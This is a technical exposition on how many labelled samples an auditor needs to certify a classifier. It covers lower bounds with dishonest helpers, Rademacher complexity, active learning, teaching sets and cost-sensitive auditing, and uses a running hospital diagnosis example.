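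Two populations each consist of d equally common types of patient, represented by d points that the class shatters. In the coin-flip population, each patient's label is a fair coin flip. Every classifier errs on half of the patients, so the one that always answers 1 is tied for best in the class. In the leaning population, each type has a hidden favoured label, chosen at random, which a patient of that type has with probability 1/2 + ε. Because the class shatters the points, some classifier in it predicts every type's favoured label and errs on only 1/2 − ε of patients. The classifier that always answers 1 still errs on about half, so its excess error is about ε. If the lean is slightly larger than ε, the auditor has to accept this classifier in the coin-flip population and reject it in the leaning one.

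A single patient of a given type is no evidence either way, because the favoured label is as likely to be 0 as 1. Two patients of different types do not help either, because the favoured labels of different types are unrelated. The evidence comes from patients of the same type. In the coin-flip population, two such patients have the same label with probability 1/2. In the leaning population, the probability is

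(1/2 + ε)² + (1/2 − ε)² = 1/2 + 2ε²

A sample of n patients contains about n²/(2d) pairs of the same type. The lean therefore adds about n²ε²/d matching pairs. Chance alone makes the number of matching pairs vary, with a standard deviation of about n/√(8d). The ratio of signal to noise is

√8 · n · ε²/√d

and it becomes large only when n is of order √d/ε².

For the running case, √d/ε² is about 12,650. A sample of that size contains about 80,000 pairs of patients of the same type. In the coin-flip population, about 40,000 of those pairs have matching labels, give or take 141. In the leaning population, about 400 more match, which is enough to notice. With 2,000 patients, there are only about 2,000 such pairs, and the lean adds about 10 matches to a count that varies by about 22.

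Counting pairs is only one way to use the sample, so the proof also has to exclude every other way. Mutreja and Shafer use an inequality that Liam Paninski proved in 2008. It concerns the total variation distance between two sources of data, which is the largest possible difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For n labelled patients from the coin-flip population and n from the leaning one, the distance is at most

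½ · √( exp(16n²ε⁴/d) − 1 )

The square root of d appears because the favoured labels are random. Two independent random choices typically agree on half of the d types, give or take a number on the order of √d, so a sample that fits one choice fits most others almost equally well. Paninski also gave a matching test. According to *As Easy as ABC* (2021), it counts the symbols that appear exactly once in the sample and needs on the order of √m/ε² samples for m possible symbols. In the audit, a symbol is a patient type paired with a label, so m is 2d. The test works only when ε is not too small for the number of symbols, but later tests cover smaller ε.

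A helper cannot lower the floor on how many random labels the auditor must draw, for the same reason it cannot replace the auditor's own draws when the audit measures a single error rate. In the leaning population, a dishonest helper can imitate an honest helper from the coin-flip population by generating coin-flip data. This holds even if the helper has unlimited computing power and knows the population exactly.

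It also holds if the auditor knows exactly how measurements are distributed across patients, because the two populations have the same input distribution and differ only in their labels. Unlimited unlabelled records therefore do not reduce the number of labels needed.

PAC verification lets the auditor output a classifier other than the one under audit, so the lower-bound proof needs an extra step. Mutreja and Shafer use a lean of 4ε and turn any verification protocol into a test for the lean. They draw the auditor's samples from the unknown population and simulate a helper that has coin-flip data. If the auditor outputs a classifier, they measure its error on fewer than 3/ε² further samples. In the coin-flip population, no classifier has error below one half. In the leaning population, a sound auditor either rejects or outputs a classifier with error clearly below one half. The test therefore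 distinguishes the two populations, and Paninski's inequality gives a lower bound on the number of labels the protocol needs.

The constants in the published proof are loose. Its lower bound on the number of labels, (0.005·√d − 3)/ε², is negative, and so uninformative, unless d exceeds 360,000. Applying Paninski's inequality directly to the running case shows that an audit needs at least about 3,000 labels.

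Every classifier also does badly on the hard population, while the hospital's supplier claims an error of 15%. To match that claim, suppose 30% of patients belong to ambiguous types with coin-flip labels and 70% belong to one type with a clear diagnosis. A classifier that gets the clear cases right errs on 15% of all patients. A rival with an error of 10% exists if the ambiguous labels lean by about 17 points, and a lean that large is easier to detect. The same scaling then gives about 3,800 labels instead of 12,650.

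With a helper's written proof, an auditor can match the lower bound on the number of labels for some classes. That bound depends on the labels being noisy. When each example's label is fixed, the auditor can use fewer labels than the bound by checking a helper's labels against its own.

### When the auditor needs nearly d labels

The lower bound applies to every class, but some classes are much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one, the class of joined thresholds, for which an auditor without a helper needs nearly d samples just to estimate the best-in-class error. The class divides the line from 0 to d into d segments of length 1 and gives each segment its own threshold. Its VC dimension is d because the d thresholds can be set independently.

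Goldwasser and colleagues fix two error rates α < β, both below one half, and prove that any test that tells whether opt is at most α or at least β needs on the order of d/log d random labelled samples. Their proof shows that an auditor could also use such a test to solve a counting problem. A bag contains some of d possible items, and each item in the bag comes up with probability at least 1/d on every draw. The task is to tell from random draws whether the bag contains few or many different items. Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved in 2010 that this takes on the order of d/log d draws.

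To turn the counting problem into an audit, we flip a fair coin for each sample. On heads, we draw an item i from the bag and produce a point a quarter of the way along segment i, with label 1. On tails, we pick a segment at random and produce a point three quarters of the way along it, with label 0. If item i is in the bag, segment i has a 1 on the left and a 0 on the right. A threshold must get one of them wrong, and the smaller of the two errors adds 1/(2d). If item i is not in the bag, the segment has only the 0, and a high cut-off gets it right. The best-in-class error, opt, is therefore the number of items in the bag divided by 2d. With 1,000 possible items, opt is 12.5% for a bag of 250 and 37.5% for a bag of 750.

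Counting the items in the bag is hard because some may never be drawn. If all items were equally likely, repeated draws would soon reveal how many there are. The hard cases have unequal probabilities, chosen so that a bag with few items and a bag with many produce nearly the same number of items seen once, twice, three times and so on.

In this construction, each position has a fixed label, but the auditor doesn't know how common each position is. This is the opposite of the situation with the leaning labels. Relaxing the standard does not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that learning a classifier with error at most 2·opt + ε also takes on the order of d/log d samples, because an auditor could measure such a classifier's error with a constant number of further labels and so tell an opt of 1/8 from one of 3/8.

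This bound describes how the number of labels grows with d when the gap between α and β is fixed. With the constant set to 1, d/log d is about 145 for d = 1,000, far below the number of labels needed to measure one classifier to within a few points. For d = 1,000,000, it is about 72,000, while √d is 1,000. A helper can reduce the number of labels for joined thresholds back to the order of √d.

### A class for which a helper saves almost nothing

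Goldwasser and colleagues also construct classes for which a helper is almost useless if the auditor must output a classifier from the class. Each class has VC dimension at most about d·log d, and the auditor needs on the order of d random samples even with the helper. Learning from scratch takes only a logarithmic factor more.

The inputs are n = 2d² points, and each classifier in the class labels exactly half of them 1. The class is a large random collection of such classifiers, chosen so that any two share at most three quarters of the points they label 1. Every point's true label is 1, so a classifier errs exactly on the points it labels 0. The auditor knows all this, but not how often each point occurs.

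In the uniform population, all points are equally common and every classifier in the class errs half the time, so all of them are best in class and an honest helper can get one accepted. In a one-sided population, the only points that occur are those that one hidden classifier labels 1, and they are equally common. The hidden classifier makes no mistakes, and every other classifier in the class errs at least a quarter of the time.

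An auditor with far fewer than √n samples, where √n is about 1.4·d, will probably not see any point twice in either population. The collection is rich enough that a few distinct points from a randomly chosen half look almost exactly like a few distinct points from the whole. A dishonest helper can therefore pretend that the population is uniform, and the auditor will accept some classifier g. But the sample could equally well have come from the one-sided population of either of two hidden classifiers that overlap little. To have an error below 1/8 in both one-sided populations, g would have to give label 1 to nearly all the points of both. It gives label 1 to only half of all points, which is too few to cover both, so it fails in at least one of the two populations.

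The argument fails if the auditor may output any classifier, because the rule that always answers 1 makes no errors and the auditor can confirm this with a few labels. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point for any population where each input has a fixed label. The helper can send the labelling rule, and the auditor needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² labels to check it.

This workaround does not help an auditor who must decide about one given classifier from the class. That classifier is the best in its class in the uniform population, but its excess error is at least 25 percentage points in almost every one-sided population. The auditor cannot tell the two kinds of population apart from the same samples, and so again needs on the order of d labels. With δ = 5%, the proof covers samples of up to about a tenth of d, so the constant is modest.

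### Complexity measured on the actual population

The VC dimension depends on the hardest possible set of points, and the hospital's patient data may be much simpler. If the 999 measurements were all weighted sums of ten underlying factors, every linear classifier on the measurements would be a linear classifier on the ten factors, and the effective VC dimension would be 11. Learning from scratch would then take about 5,600 labels instead of 400,000, with the constant set to 1.

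Rademacher complexity captures this difference. Draw m points from the population, give each one a label by flipping a fair coin, and find the classifier in the class that agrees best with the coin flips. Score each agreement as +1 and each disagreement as −1, and take the average over the m points, ignoring its sign. Bun and colleagues define the Rademacher complexity of the class at size m as the expected value of this best score over random points and random coin flips. In symbols,

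R_m = E[ max over f in the class of | (1/m) · Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) | ]

where the σᵢ are the coin flips and f(xᵢ) is the classifier's answer, both written as +1 or −1. If the best classifier matches 55% of the coin flips, the score is 0.10. If the class can produce every labelling of the sample, the score is 1. For linear classifiers on d well-spread measurements, R_m is of order √(d/m) once m is larger than d.

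This quantity controls uniform convergence on the population in question, meaning that the measured error of every classifier is within R_m of its true error, plus a term of order √(log(1/δ)/m) that does not depend on the class. An auditor can estimate R_m without any labels, because coin flips take their place. Bun and colleagues note that one sample of points and one round of coin flips give a good estimate with high probability. An auditor with many unlabelled records can therefore find out beforehand roughly how many labels learning afresh would take. The estimate requires searching for the best-fitting classifier, which can take a lot of computation.

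Bun and colleagues also prove a lower bound in these terms for testable verification, where an honest helper has to succeed only when the inputs follow one known distribution, but a dishonest helper must fail on every population. If R_m exceeds 4ε for some m ≥ C/ε⁴, where C is a constant, the auditor needs on the order of √m labelled samples.

The proof again uses the fact that small samples rarely contain repeats. Draw m patients from the known distribution, give them coin-flip labels and split them at random into two halves. When the Rademacher complexity is high, some classifier fits the labels noticeably better in one half than in the other. One of the halves, treated as its own population, then has a best-in-class error clearly below 1/2. An auditor who draws far fewer than √m times from that half will probably never see the same record twice. The draws then look exactly like fresh patients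 with coin-flip labels, so the auditor will believe a helper who claims that they are.

This bound complements that of Mutreja and Shafer, whose hard population sits on a shattered set that may not resemble the hospital's patients. Bun and colleagues start from a given distribution of inputs, so their lower bound is smaller when the class is simple on those inputs. Their bound also grows more slowly as the tolerance ε shrinks. If R_m is about √(d/m), it stays above 4ε until m reaches d/(16ε²), and the lower bound is then √d/(4ε) rather than √d/ε². The theorem does not apply to the running case, where m would be about 25,000 while 1/ε⁴ is 160,000. For it to apply at this tolerance, d would have to be at least about 6,400 even if C were 1.

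### An exception for some linear models

In all of these hard populations, one patient gives little information about another unless they are of the same type or share a record. But with linear models on well-behaved measurements, any two patients can be compared because they have some measurements in common. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, use this to estimate how well the best linear model can do, even with too few samples to learn that model.

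Their basic result concerns predicting a number y, such as next year's blood pressure, from d measurements x. It estimates the share of the variation in y that the best linear formula explains. It assumes that the measurements and y each have mean zero and variance 1, that the measurements are uncorrelated, and that extreme values are not too frequent. The relation between x and y can be anything.

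The method takes every pair of patients i and j, multiplies their outcomes together, and multiplies the result by the inner product of their measurements:

yᵢ · yⱼ · (xᵢ · xⱼ)

The average over all pairs is an unbiased estimate of the explained share. For one patient, y·x has mean β, the vector of the best linear coefficients. For two independent patients, the product above therefore has mean β·β, which is the explained share when the measurements are uncorrelated with variance 1. Each product is noisy, with a typical size of √d when the measurements explain nothing. But n patients form about n²/2 pairs, so the standard deviation of the average is only about √(2d)/n.

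With 999 measurements, about 900 patients are enough to estimate the explained share with a standard error of 5 points, even though the formula has more coefficients than there are patients. With 100,000 measurements, the same precision takes about 9,000 patients. No method can improve on this growth with √d, because with fewer patients none can reliably tell pure noise from an outcome that is 99% predictable.

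For classification, Kong and Valiant need much stronger assumptions. The measurements must follow a normal distribution, and the probability of label 1 must be a logistic function of a weighted sum of them, so that it rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sum increases. If the measurements are also uncorrelated with equal variance, n labelled samples are enough to estimate the error of the best linear classifier to within the order of (√d/n)^(1/2). Estimating it to within ε therefore takes on the order of √d/ε² labels. With the constant set to 1, that is about 12,650 labels in the running case, against 400,000 for learning from scratch. Under these assumptions, an auditor without a helper can match the general lower bound for audits with a helper.

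The saving shrinks quickly when the assumptions weaken. If the measurements have unknown correlations, the count grows in the worst case as d^(1−ε) multiplied by a power of 1/ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, d^(1−ε) alone is about 700, so almost none of the saving in d remains. When the task is to predict numbers, an auditor can use on the order of d/ε² unlabelled records to estimate and remove the correlations, which is practical for a hospital with a large archive. Kong and Valiant prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to d if there is no limit on the correlations or the size of the coefficients, because the whole signal may then lie in a combination of measurements that hardly varies between patients.

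Kong and Valiant report that the classification method also works well on real data that do not meet its assumptions. An auditor should still be cautious, because the logistic model assumes the two labels are equally common, while most diseases are rare. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when one normally distributed measurement is in its top 5%. A linear classifier with the right cut-off makes no mistakes, yet the best linear formula explains only about 22% of the variation in the labels. An auditor who inferred the best-in-class error from that 22% would estimate it to be far above zero, and could accept a poor classifier as near-optimal.

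## Choosing which points to label

An auditor who receives patients at random pays for many diagnoses that cannot affect the verdict. But the hospital stores thousands of blood samples, and the auditor can choose which ones go to the specialist. The savings depend on what the auditor already knows about the possible rival classifiers, and are largest when a single rival has been named in advance.

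### One named rival

Suppose a competitor offers the hospital another classifier, g. Wherever g and the supplier's classifier h give the same answer, they are right together or wrong together, so those patients add nothing to the difference between the two errors. Only the points on which g and h disagree, their disagreement region, can separate them. Let D be the share of patients in that region, and let q be the share of those patients for whom g is right. With two possible labels, exactly one classifier is right at each disagreement, so

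err(h) − err(g) = D·q − D·(1 − q) = D·(2q − 1)

The auditor can measure D without any labels by running both classifiers on stored records, and 100,000 records give it to within about half a percentage point. Labels are needed only for q. To know the difference in error to within t, the auditor must know q to within t/(2D), and Hoeffding's inequality then gives

n = 2D²·ln(2/δ)/t²

If the classifiers disagree on 10% of patients, a margin of 2.5 points with δ = 0.05 takes 118 labels. An auditor who cannot choose which patients to label would need about 1,180 random labels to collect 118 from the disagreement region. If D is at most 5%, the auditor needs no labels, because h cannot be more than 5 points worse than g.

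The formula also holds for noisy labels, since q is only a rate. The disagreement region cannot be very large when both classifiers are good, because one of them is wrong at every disagreement, so D is at most the sum of their errors. A supplier's classifier with 15% error and a rival with 10% error disagree on at most 25% of patients, and comparing them takes at most about 740 labels. An auditor can use the same method to settle a dispute between two helpers who back different classifiers.

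If each point always has the same label and two classifiers disagree on only K points, an auditor who knows how common each point is can compare the classifiers exactly by labeling those K points. Labeling randomly drawn points can take many more labels. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner using random labels needs at least on the order of K^(1/3)/ε of them to come within ε of the better classifier's error. In the population they use for the proof, the K points share a small total probability equally, so a random sample misses most of them. For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is about 10,000 random labels with the constant set to 1, compared with 1,000 chosen ones.

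### A short list of rivals

An auditor with k named rivals can run the comparison once per rival and divide δ among the k comparisons. For 20 rivals that each disagree with h on 10% of patients, this takes about 214 labels per rival, or 4,280 in total.

If the disagreement regions overlap, the auditor can use fewer labels by drawing random patients from all the regions together and scoring every rival on the same labels. Let u be the share of patients on whom at least one rival disagrees with h. The auditor then needs 2u²·ln(2k/δ)/t² labels, which is about 1,930 when u is 30%. Pooling needs fewer labels than separate comparisons whenever u is smaller than D·√k, or 45% in this example. If the rivals disagree with h on entirely different patients, separate comparisons need fewer.

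Certifying h against a whole class is much harder than certifying it against a list of rivals. For almost any patient, some linear classifier disagrees with h, even among the classifiers that differ from h on only a few percent of the population. The rivals' combined disagreement region therefore covers nearly everyone, and choosing points saves no labels until the auditor can eliminate rivals.

### When some classifier in the class is perfect

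Competing classifiers are easy to rule out when the labels are fixed and the auditor knows that some classifier in the class gets all of them right, because a single wrong prediction eliminates a classifier permanently.

To test a threshold classifier h with cut-off c, the auditor uses unlabelled records to find a point a below c and a point b above c, such that a share ε of the population lies between each point and c. The auditor then asks for the labels of a and b. If a has label 0 and b has label 1, the perfect cut-off lies between them, so h errs on at most a share ε of the population. Otherwise, the perfect cut-off lies below a or above b, so h errs on at least a share ε.

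Two labels are therefore enough at any tolerance, whereas testing h on random points takes 60 labels at a tolerance of 5% and about 3,000 at 0.1%. Finding a good threshold from scratch takes more labels, but still very few. Hino (2020), in *Active Learning*, describes the usual method, a binary search. The learner asks for the label of the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain the cut-off, and repeats. Each label halves the interval, so about ten labels are enough for a tolerance of 0.1%.

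This method depends on the assumption of a perfect classifier. In the toy population where the true label is 1 only between 0.5 and 0.85, the threshold at 0.5 errs on 15% of points. With a tolerance of 5%, the auditor would label the points at 0.45 and 0.55, get 0 and 1, and wrongly conclude that the error is at most 5%. Testing the assumption first would not save labels, because a test on random labels that showed h to be nearly perfect would already have certified h.

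### Certifying that there are no positives

For intervals, the number of labels needed can depend greatly on the classifier being audited. If h assigns label 1 to an interval containing more than a share ε of the population, four labels certify it, one just inside and one just outside each end. The inner labels show that the perfect interval extends nearly as far as h's interval, and the outer labels show that it extends little further.

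Now suppose that h labels everything 0, so that the claim is "no positives anywhere". If the line is divided into 1/ε blocks, each with a share ε of the population, a rival interval might cover any one of them, and the auditor can rule it out only by labeling a point in that block. If the auditor labels points in m blocks and the positives fill one block chosen at random, the auditor misses them with probability 1 − mε. To accept h reliably when there are no positives, and to reject it reliably when one block is positive, the auditor needs m to be at least (1 − 2δ)/ε, which is 900 labels at a tolerance of 0.1% and δ = 0.05. Choosing the points saves only a factor of about three over random testing, because its only advantage is that the auditor never looks in the same block twice.

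A similar obstacle appears when a disease is rare. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear classifiers on normally distributed measurements, where the learner can query the label of any point. If one label has a share p of the population, the learner needs on the order of 1/p or 1/ε queries, whichever is smaller, in addition to those that depend on the number of measurements. Without noise, the learner could avoid this requirement by querying extremely unusual points, where the rare label is easy to find, but even an exponentially small amount of noise can make those queries useless. The hospital's auditor could not use them anyway, because the auditor can only ask about real patients.

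### Reaching a low error and proving it

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, use the interval example to distinguish the number of labels an algorithm needs to find a classifier with error at most ε from the number it needs to also output a valid bound showing this. The two numbers usually differ by at most a constant factor when the points to label are drawn at random, but they can differ by far more when the algorithm chooses the points.

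One algorithm for intervals requests labels for random points until it finds a positive one, then runs a binary search on each side of that point. If the true interval has width w, the algorithm needs about 1/w labels to find it and a few dozen more to locate both ends precisely. If there is no interval, the algorithm's output of "no positives" is correct before it requests any labels. However, no number of negative labels can confirm this, because the random points may have missed a narrow interval.

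Balcan and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. For any class with a finite VC dimension and any distribution of inputs, some algorithm that chooses which points to label reaches error ε with a number of labels that grows more slowly than 1/ε. The result holds for perfect classes, and the number of labels includes a factor that depends on the true labelling, such as 1/w for intervals. An auditor does not know that factor and so cannot tell when the algorithm has had enough labels. Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) explains that several earlier negative results about choosing labels apply only to algorithms that must verify their own accuracy. Those results still apply to an auditor, who has to verify the classifier's accuracy.

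The points that certify a classifier h form a teaching set, a set on which no other classifier in the class gives the same labels as h. An audit only has to rule out classifiers that differ from h on more than a fraction ε of the population. By this looser standard, a threshold needs two points, an interval of reasonable width needs four, and the empty interval needs about 1/ε. Hanneke traces the underlying measure, the teaching dimension, to Goldman and Kearns in 1995.

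Because the auditor already has h, it can choose the whole teaching set before requesting any labels and accept h only if every label matches h's prediction. A learner has no given classifier to check, so it has to use each label to choose the next point, as in binary search.

Some classifiers have no small teaching set, even in simple classes. If s equally common patients lie on a circle in the plane of two blood measurements, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so for each patient some linear classifier calls only that patient sick. If the tolerance is below 1/s, certifying the classifier that calls everybody healthy therefore takes all s labels. The largest s for which such an arrangement exists is the star number of the class. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) shows that the star number is 2d for decision stumps, which are single cut-offs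 on one of d measurements. Linear classifiers on two or more measurements have an infinite star number, because the circle can hold any number of patients.

Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, show that when labels contain little noise, the star number largely determines how many labels a learner must request in the worst case. Almost all the complexity measures proposed earlier equal the star number in the worst case.

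The hospital's main difficulty is that no linear classifier is perfect. Even if one were, a small teaching set would save fewer than 60 labels, because a classifier from any class passes at a tolerance of 5% if it gets 60 random patients right.

### Finding a near-best classifier when none is perfect

When every classifier in the class makes mistakes, a single mistake is not enough to rule one out. The auditor or learner can discard only classifiers whose measured error is clearly worse than the best. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* that most methods of this kind pick points uniformly at random from the region where the remaining classifiers disagree. As fewer classifiers remain, this region shrinks and the labels become more useful.

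The disagreement coefficient, usually written θ, measures how fast the disagreement region shrinks. For a given r, this region contains every point on which the best classifier disagrees with at least one classifier that differs from it on at most a share r of the population. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r, of the region's share of the population divided by r. For thresholds it is 2, because a cut-off can move by r in either direction. For intervals, it has no finite value when the best classifier is the empty interval, because tiny intervals can lie anywhere and together cover the whole line.

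The same quantity shows why this approach may not help the hospital. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) bounds a version of the coefficient by a multiple of √d for linear classifiers, smooth measures of error and data spread evenly over a sphere. For d = 1,000, √d is about 32. For every patient, at least two of the linear classifiers within 5 points of the best one could then disagree. The region of disagreement would not start to shrink until the learner had ruled out classifiers more than about 3 points from the best.

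Beygelzimer and colleagues also propose a method that avoids a common failure of earlier algorithms, which could settle on a poor classifier if none was perfect. It uses importance sampling and is more likely to request labels for points on which the surviving classifiers differ more. In an experiment on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, the method matched a learner that saw every label while requesting fewer than a third of them. A simpler variant, tried on five standard data sets, used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error was within a percentage point of the full learner's on four of them and three percentage points lower on the fifth. These experiments show that the method found good classifiers on those data sets with fewer labels, but they do not certify that no better classifier exists.

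There is also a limit that no choice of points can beat. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of

d·opt²/ε²

chosen labels to find a classifier within ε of the best in its class. The result strengthens an earlier bound of opt²/ε² by Matti Kääriäinen. The squared error comes from the comparison of two classifiers. Two classifiers with errors near opt disagree on at most about 2·opt of the population, and putting D = 2·opt into the formula for one named rival gives a count proportional to opt²/ε².

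The factor d comes from a population similar to the leaning population that limits random samples. One common type of patient has a clear diagnosis. The remaining d − 1 types are rare, have ambiguous labels and together make up slightly more than 2·opt of the population. Each rare type leans towards one label, and the class shatters the types, so the best classifier predicts the more likely label for every type. A learner that predicts the less likely label for more than a quarter of the rare types has an excess error above ε. Learning which way one type leans gives no information about the others, so the learner has to request labels separately for most of the d − 1 types.

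For d = 1,000, a best-in-class error (opt) of 10% and a tolerance of 5%, the formula gives 4,000 labels with the constant set to 1, compared with 40,000 for randomly chosen points. The tenfold difference comes from the extra factor of opt, which arises because a learner that chooses its points can stop labeling patients whose diagnosis is clear. The constant in the proof is small, so the proof shows only that about 130 labels are necessary.

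It was long unclear whether a learner could always reach this rate, because every general method carried an extra factor such as the disagreement coefficient. Hanneke settled the question in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) with an algorithm whose label count has no such factor in its leading term. For every class, that term is the count for random labels multiplied by a factor proportional to opt. It dominates when the tolerance is much smaller than opt, but at the hospital, where opt might be only twice the tolerance, the remaining terms could also matter.

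Much of the labeling goes to patients whose labels are close to coin flips. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, reduces it by letting the classifier abstain on such patients for a fixed penalty slightly below the expected error of guessing. The learner then doesn't have to find out which way a nearly balanced label leans, and the number of labels can grow with the logarithm of 1/ε. A hospital might like a classifier that refers doubtful patients to a doctor, but the certificate would then compare it with a different benchmark, because the hospital would no longer count a referral as a mistake.

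These results are all about finding a near-best classifier, while the auditor has to certify an existing classifier, h. An upper bound on the number of labels needed to find a near-best classifier is still useful, because the auditor can learn one and judge h by comparing the two on the points where they disagree. A lower bound on finding does not imply a lower bound on certifying, because the auditor does not have to produce a better classifier.

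### Asking about the same point twice

Noisy labels make the difference between finding and certifying especially large. An auditor who labels randomly drawn patients needs on the order of √d/ε² labels to tell the coin-flip population from the leaning one, in which each type of patient has a hidden favoured label that occurs with probability 1/2 + ε.

An auditor who can choose simply picks one type and asks for its label m times. In the coin-flip population, the share of 1s is close to 50%. In the leaning population, it is close to 50% plus or minus ε. The auditor decides that the type leans if the share is more than ε/2 away from one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a wrong decision is at most

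2·exp(−2m·(ε/2)²) = 2·exp(−mε²/2)

Setting this equal to δ gives m = 2·ln(2/δ)/ε², which is about 2,950 for the hospital's tolerance. This formula doesn't depend on the number of types. With a million types instead of a thousand, the proven minimum for random labels rises from about 3,000 to about 95,000, while the auditor who repeats the question still needs about 2,950.

The idea extends to populations in which the probability of the more common label varies by type. If the class shatters the types, meaning that it can label them in every possible way, the best classifier predicts the more common label of each type, and opt is the average over patients of the probability of the less common label. The auditor can estimate that average by drawing on the order of 1/ε² random patients and, for each one, requesting on the order of 1/ε² labels from patients of the same type. The total number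 of labels is on the order of 1/ε⁴, which does not depend on d. At a tolerance of 5% with the constant set to 1, that is 160,000 labels, against 400,000 for learning from random labels with d = 1,000. If the class does not shatter the types, the best classifier has to trade errors on some types against errors on others, and the average no longer gives opt.

Repeating a question helps only if the answers are independent. A specialist who sees the same blood sample twice will probably give the same diagnosis, and different specialists may rely on the same textbook or instructions. Suppose that the labels are balanced overall and that any two answers about the same patient have a correlation of 0.1. The average of the answers then has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, however many answers the auditor collects. Even a correlation of 0.01 leaves a standard deviation of 5 points,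 as large as the lean the auditor is trying to detect. Every type then appears to lean, including those in the coin-flip population, so the auditor would reject a classifier that is as good as any in its class.

Different patients of the same type would give independent answers, but with continuous measurements no two patients are exactly alike. Beygelzimer and colleagues remark that statisticians who design experiments often measure the same point repeatedly, but that this would make no sense for a learner choosing from a given collection of points. Their lower bound still holds for a learner that can label the same point repeatedly, because it must still find most of the d leans.

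### Estimating the best-in-class error from neighbouring points

When each point has one fixed label, the auditor can query neighbouring points instead of querying the same point repeatedly, provided that classifiers in the class usually give neighbours the same label. *Active Tolerant Testing* (Blum and Hu, 2017) does this for unions of d intervals on a line. A classifier in this class gives label 1 to the points in at most d intervals, and the class has VC dimension 2d. The method estimates the best-in-class error to within ε using on the order of (1/ε⁶)·log(1/ε) labels. This number does not depend on d, but the auditor also needs a pool of unlabelled points that grows in proportion to d/ε².

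The proof works because intervals are local. What happens at one end of the line hardly affects the other end, except that all parts of the line share a budget of d intervals. The method has five steps:

1. Draw the pool and sort it. By uniform convergence, the best error on the pool is close to the best error on the population.
2. Cut the sorted pool into about εd/8 pieces of equal size, so that the budget allows about 8/ε intervals per piece. Cutting an interval in two adds at most one interval per piece, which is a small share of d.
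3. Pick on the order of 1/ε³ pieces at random and ignore the rest.
4. Label random points from the chosen pieces, enough to find the best union of intervals there within a proportional share of the budget.
5. Report the error of that union as the estimate for the whole line.

With 1/ε³ pieces and a budget of about 1/ε intervals in each, the auditor has to fit on the order of 1/ε⁴ intervals. Learning from scratch takes a number of labels proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε², which gives 1/ε⁶ and hence the exponent of 6. Random pieces may need slightly more or fewer intervals than their share, but a slightly wrong budget does little harm, because removing the shortest few percent of the intervals frees that much of the budget and changes only a few percent of the labels.

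The number of labels does not depend on d, but at a tolerance of 5%, 1/ε⁶ is 64 million before including the logarithm. With all constants set to 1, the method needs fewer labels than learning from scratch only if d exceeds 1/ε⁴, or 160,000. Blum and Hu guarantee a correct estimate with probability 2/3, so an auditor who wants a failure probability of 5% also has to run the method about two dozen times and take the median. The result matters mainly because it shows that, for some classes, the number of labels need not grow with d, even when no classifier is perfect and the distribution of inputs is unknown.

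An earlier method, in *Active Property Testing* (2011), needs only on the order of 1/ε⁴ labels, but it solves an easier problem. It distinguishes a labelling that some union of d intervals fits perfectly from one where every such union mislabels more than a fraction ε of points. It does this by estimating how often nearby points have different labels, which is rare if there are few intervals. Blum and Hu point out that the method guarantees acceptance only if the best error is at most on the order of ε³. That is about 0.01% at a tolerance of 5%, so an imperfect class would usually fall outside the guarantee. They give the example of a labelling that takes 10,000 intervals to describe exactly, although 100 intervals come within ε/2 of it, in which case an auditor would want the test to accept 100 intervals as good enough.

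Joined thresholds, the class for which estimating opt takes nearly d random labels, are an example without a shared budget. Each segment of the line has its own threshold, so opt is the average of the segments' best errors, weighted by how common each segment is. The auditor can pick on the order of 1/ε² segments at random, in proportion to how common they are, and label on the order of 1/ε² points in each to estimate its best threshold error. This again takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ labels in total, whatever d is. The auditor needs a pool large enough to contain many points from each chosen segment, whereas points labeled at random fall in the same segment only by chance.

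Similar results exist for a few other classes defined by local behaviour. *Active Local Learning* (2020) estimates the best error for Lipschitz functions, whose values change by at most L per unit of distance, with a number of labels that does not depend on L. Blum and Hu also show how to estimate the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point, before its training data is labelled. The auditor draws a random point, finds its nearest neighbour in the unlabelled training set, asks for both labels and checks whether they agree. About 2,950 such pairs give the error to within 2.5 percentage points, however large the training set is. If the auditor could only get labels for randomly chosen points, the number needed would grow roughly with the square root of the training set's size.

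None of these methods covers linear classifiers on 999 measurements. A single linear boundary applies to the whole population, so the auditor cannot divide the patients into groups and solve the problem separately for each group.

### When only some answers cost money

All the counts so far weight every label equally, but in some audits the cost of a label depends on the answer. When a bank investigates a suspicious payment, the money is well spent if it finds fraud, but investigating an honest customer wastes money and goodwill. *Auditing* (Sabato, Sarwate and Srebro, 2018) studies the extreme case, in which only negative labels count toward the total.

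Suppose that every payment above some unknown amount is fraudulent and every payment below it is honest. Binary search on 100,000 payments takes about 17 labels, and most or all of them may be negative (honest). If only negative labels count, a learner can instead start with the largest payment and work downwards. Fraudulent payments don't add to the count, and the first honest one marks the cut-off, so the total is one label.

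The method also works when no cut-off is perfect. If the best cut-off makes at most k mistakes on the list, the learner continues downwards until it has found k + 1 honest payments. Any cut-off below that point would mislabel all k + 1 of them and so could not be the best. For a population rather than a list, Sabato and colleagues show that a learner that roughly knows opt, the error of the best cut-off, can find a cut-off with error at most (1 + α)·opt using on the order of 1/α² paid labels. Without that knowledge, the number of paid labels must grow with the logarithm of one over the smallest error the learner must allow for.

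The saving can be much larger in several dimensions, but it depends on which side the negatives are on. Suppose honest payments fall inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each of d quantities, and everything outside is fraud. If the box makes no errors, the learner pays for at most 2d labels, while a learner who pays for every label may have to label the entire list. If fraud is inside the box and honest payments are outside, on some lists the learner has to pay for every item.

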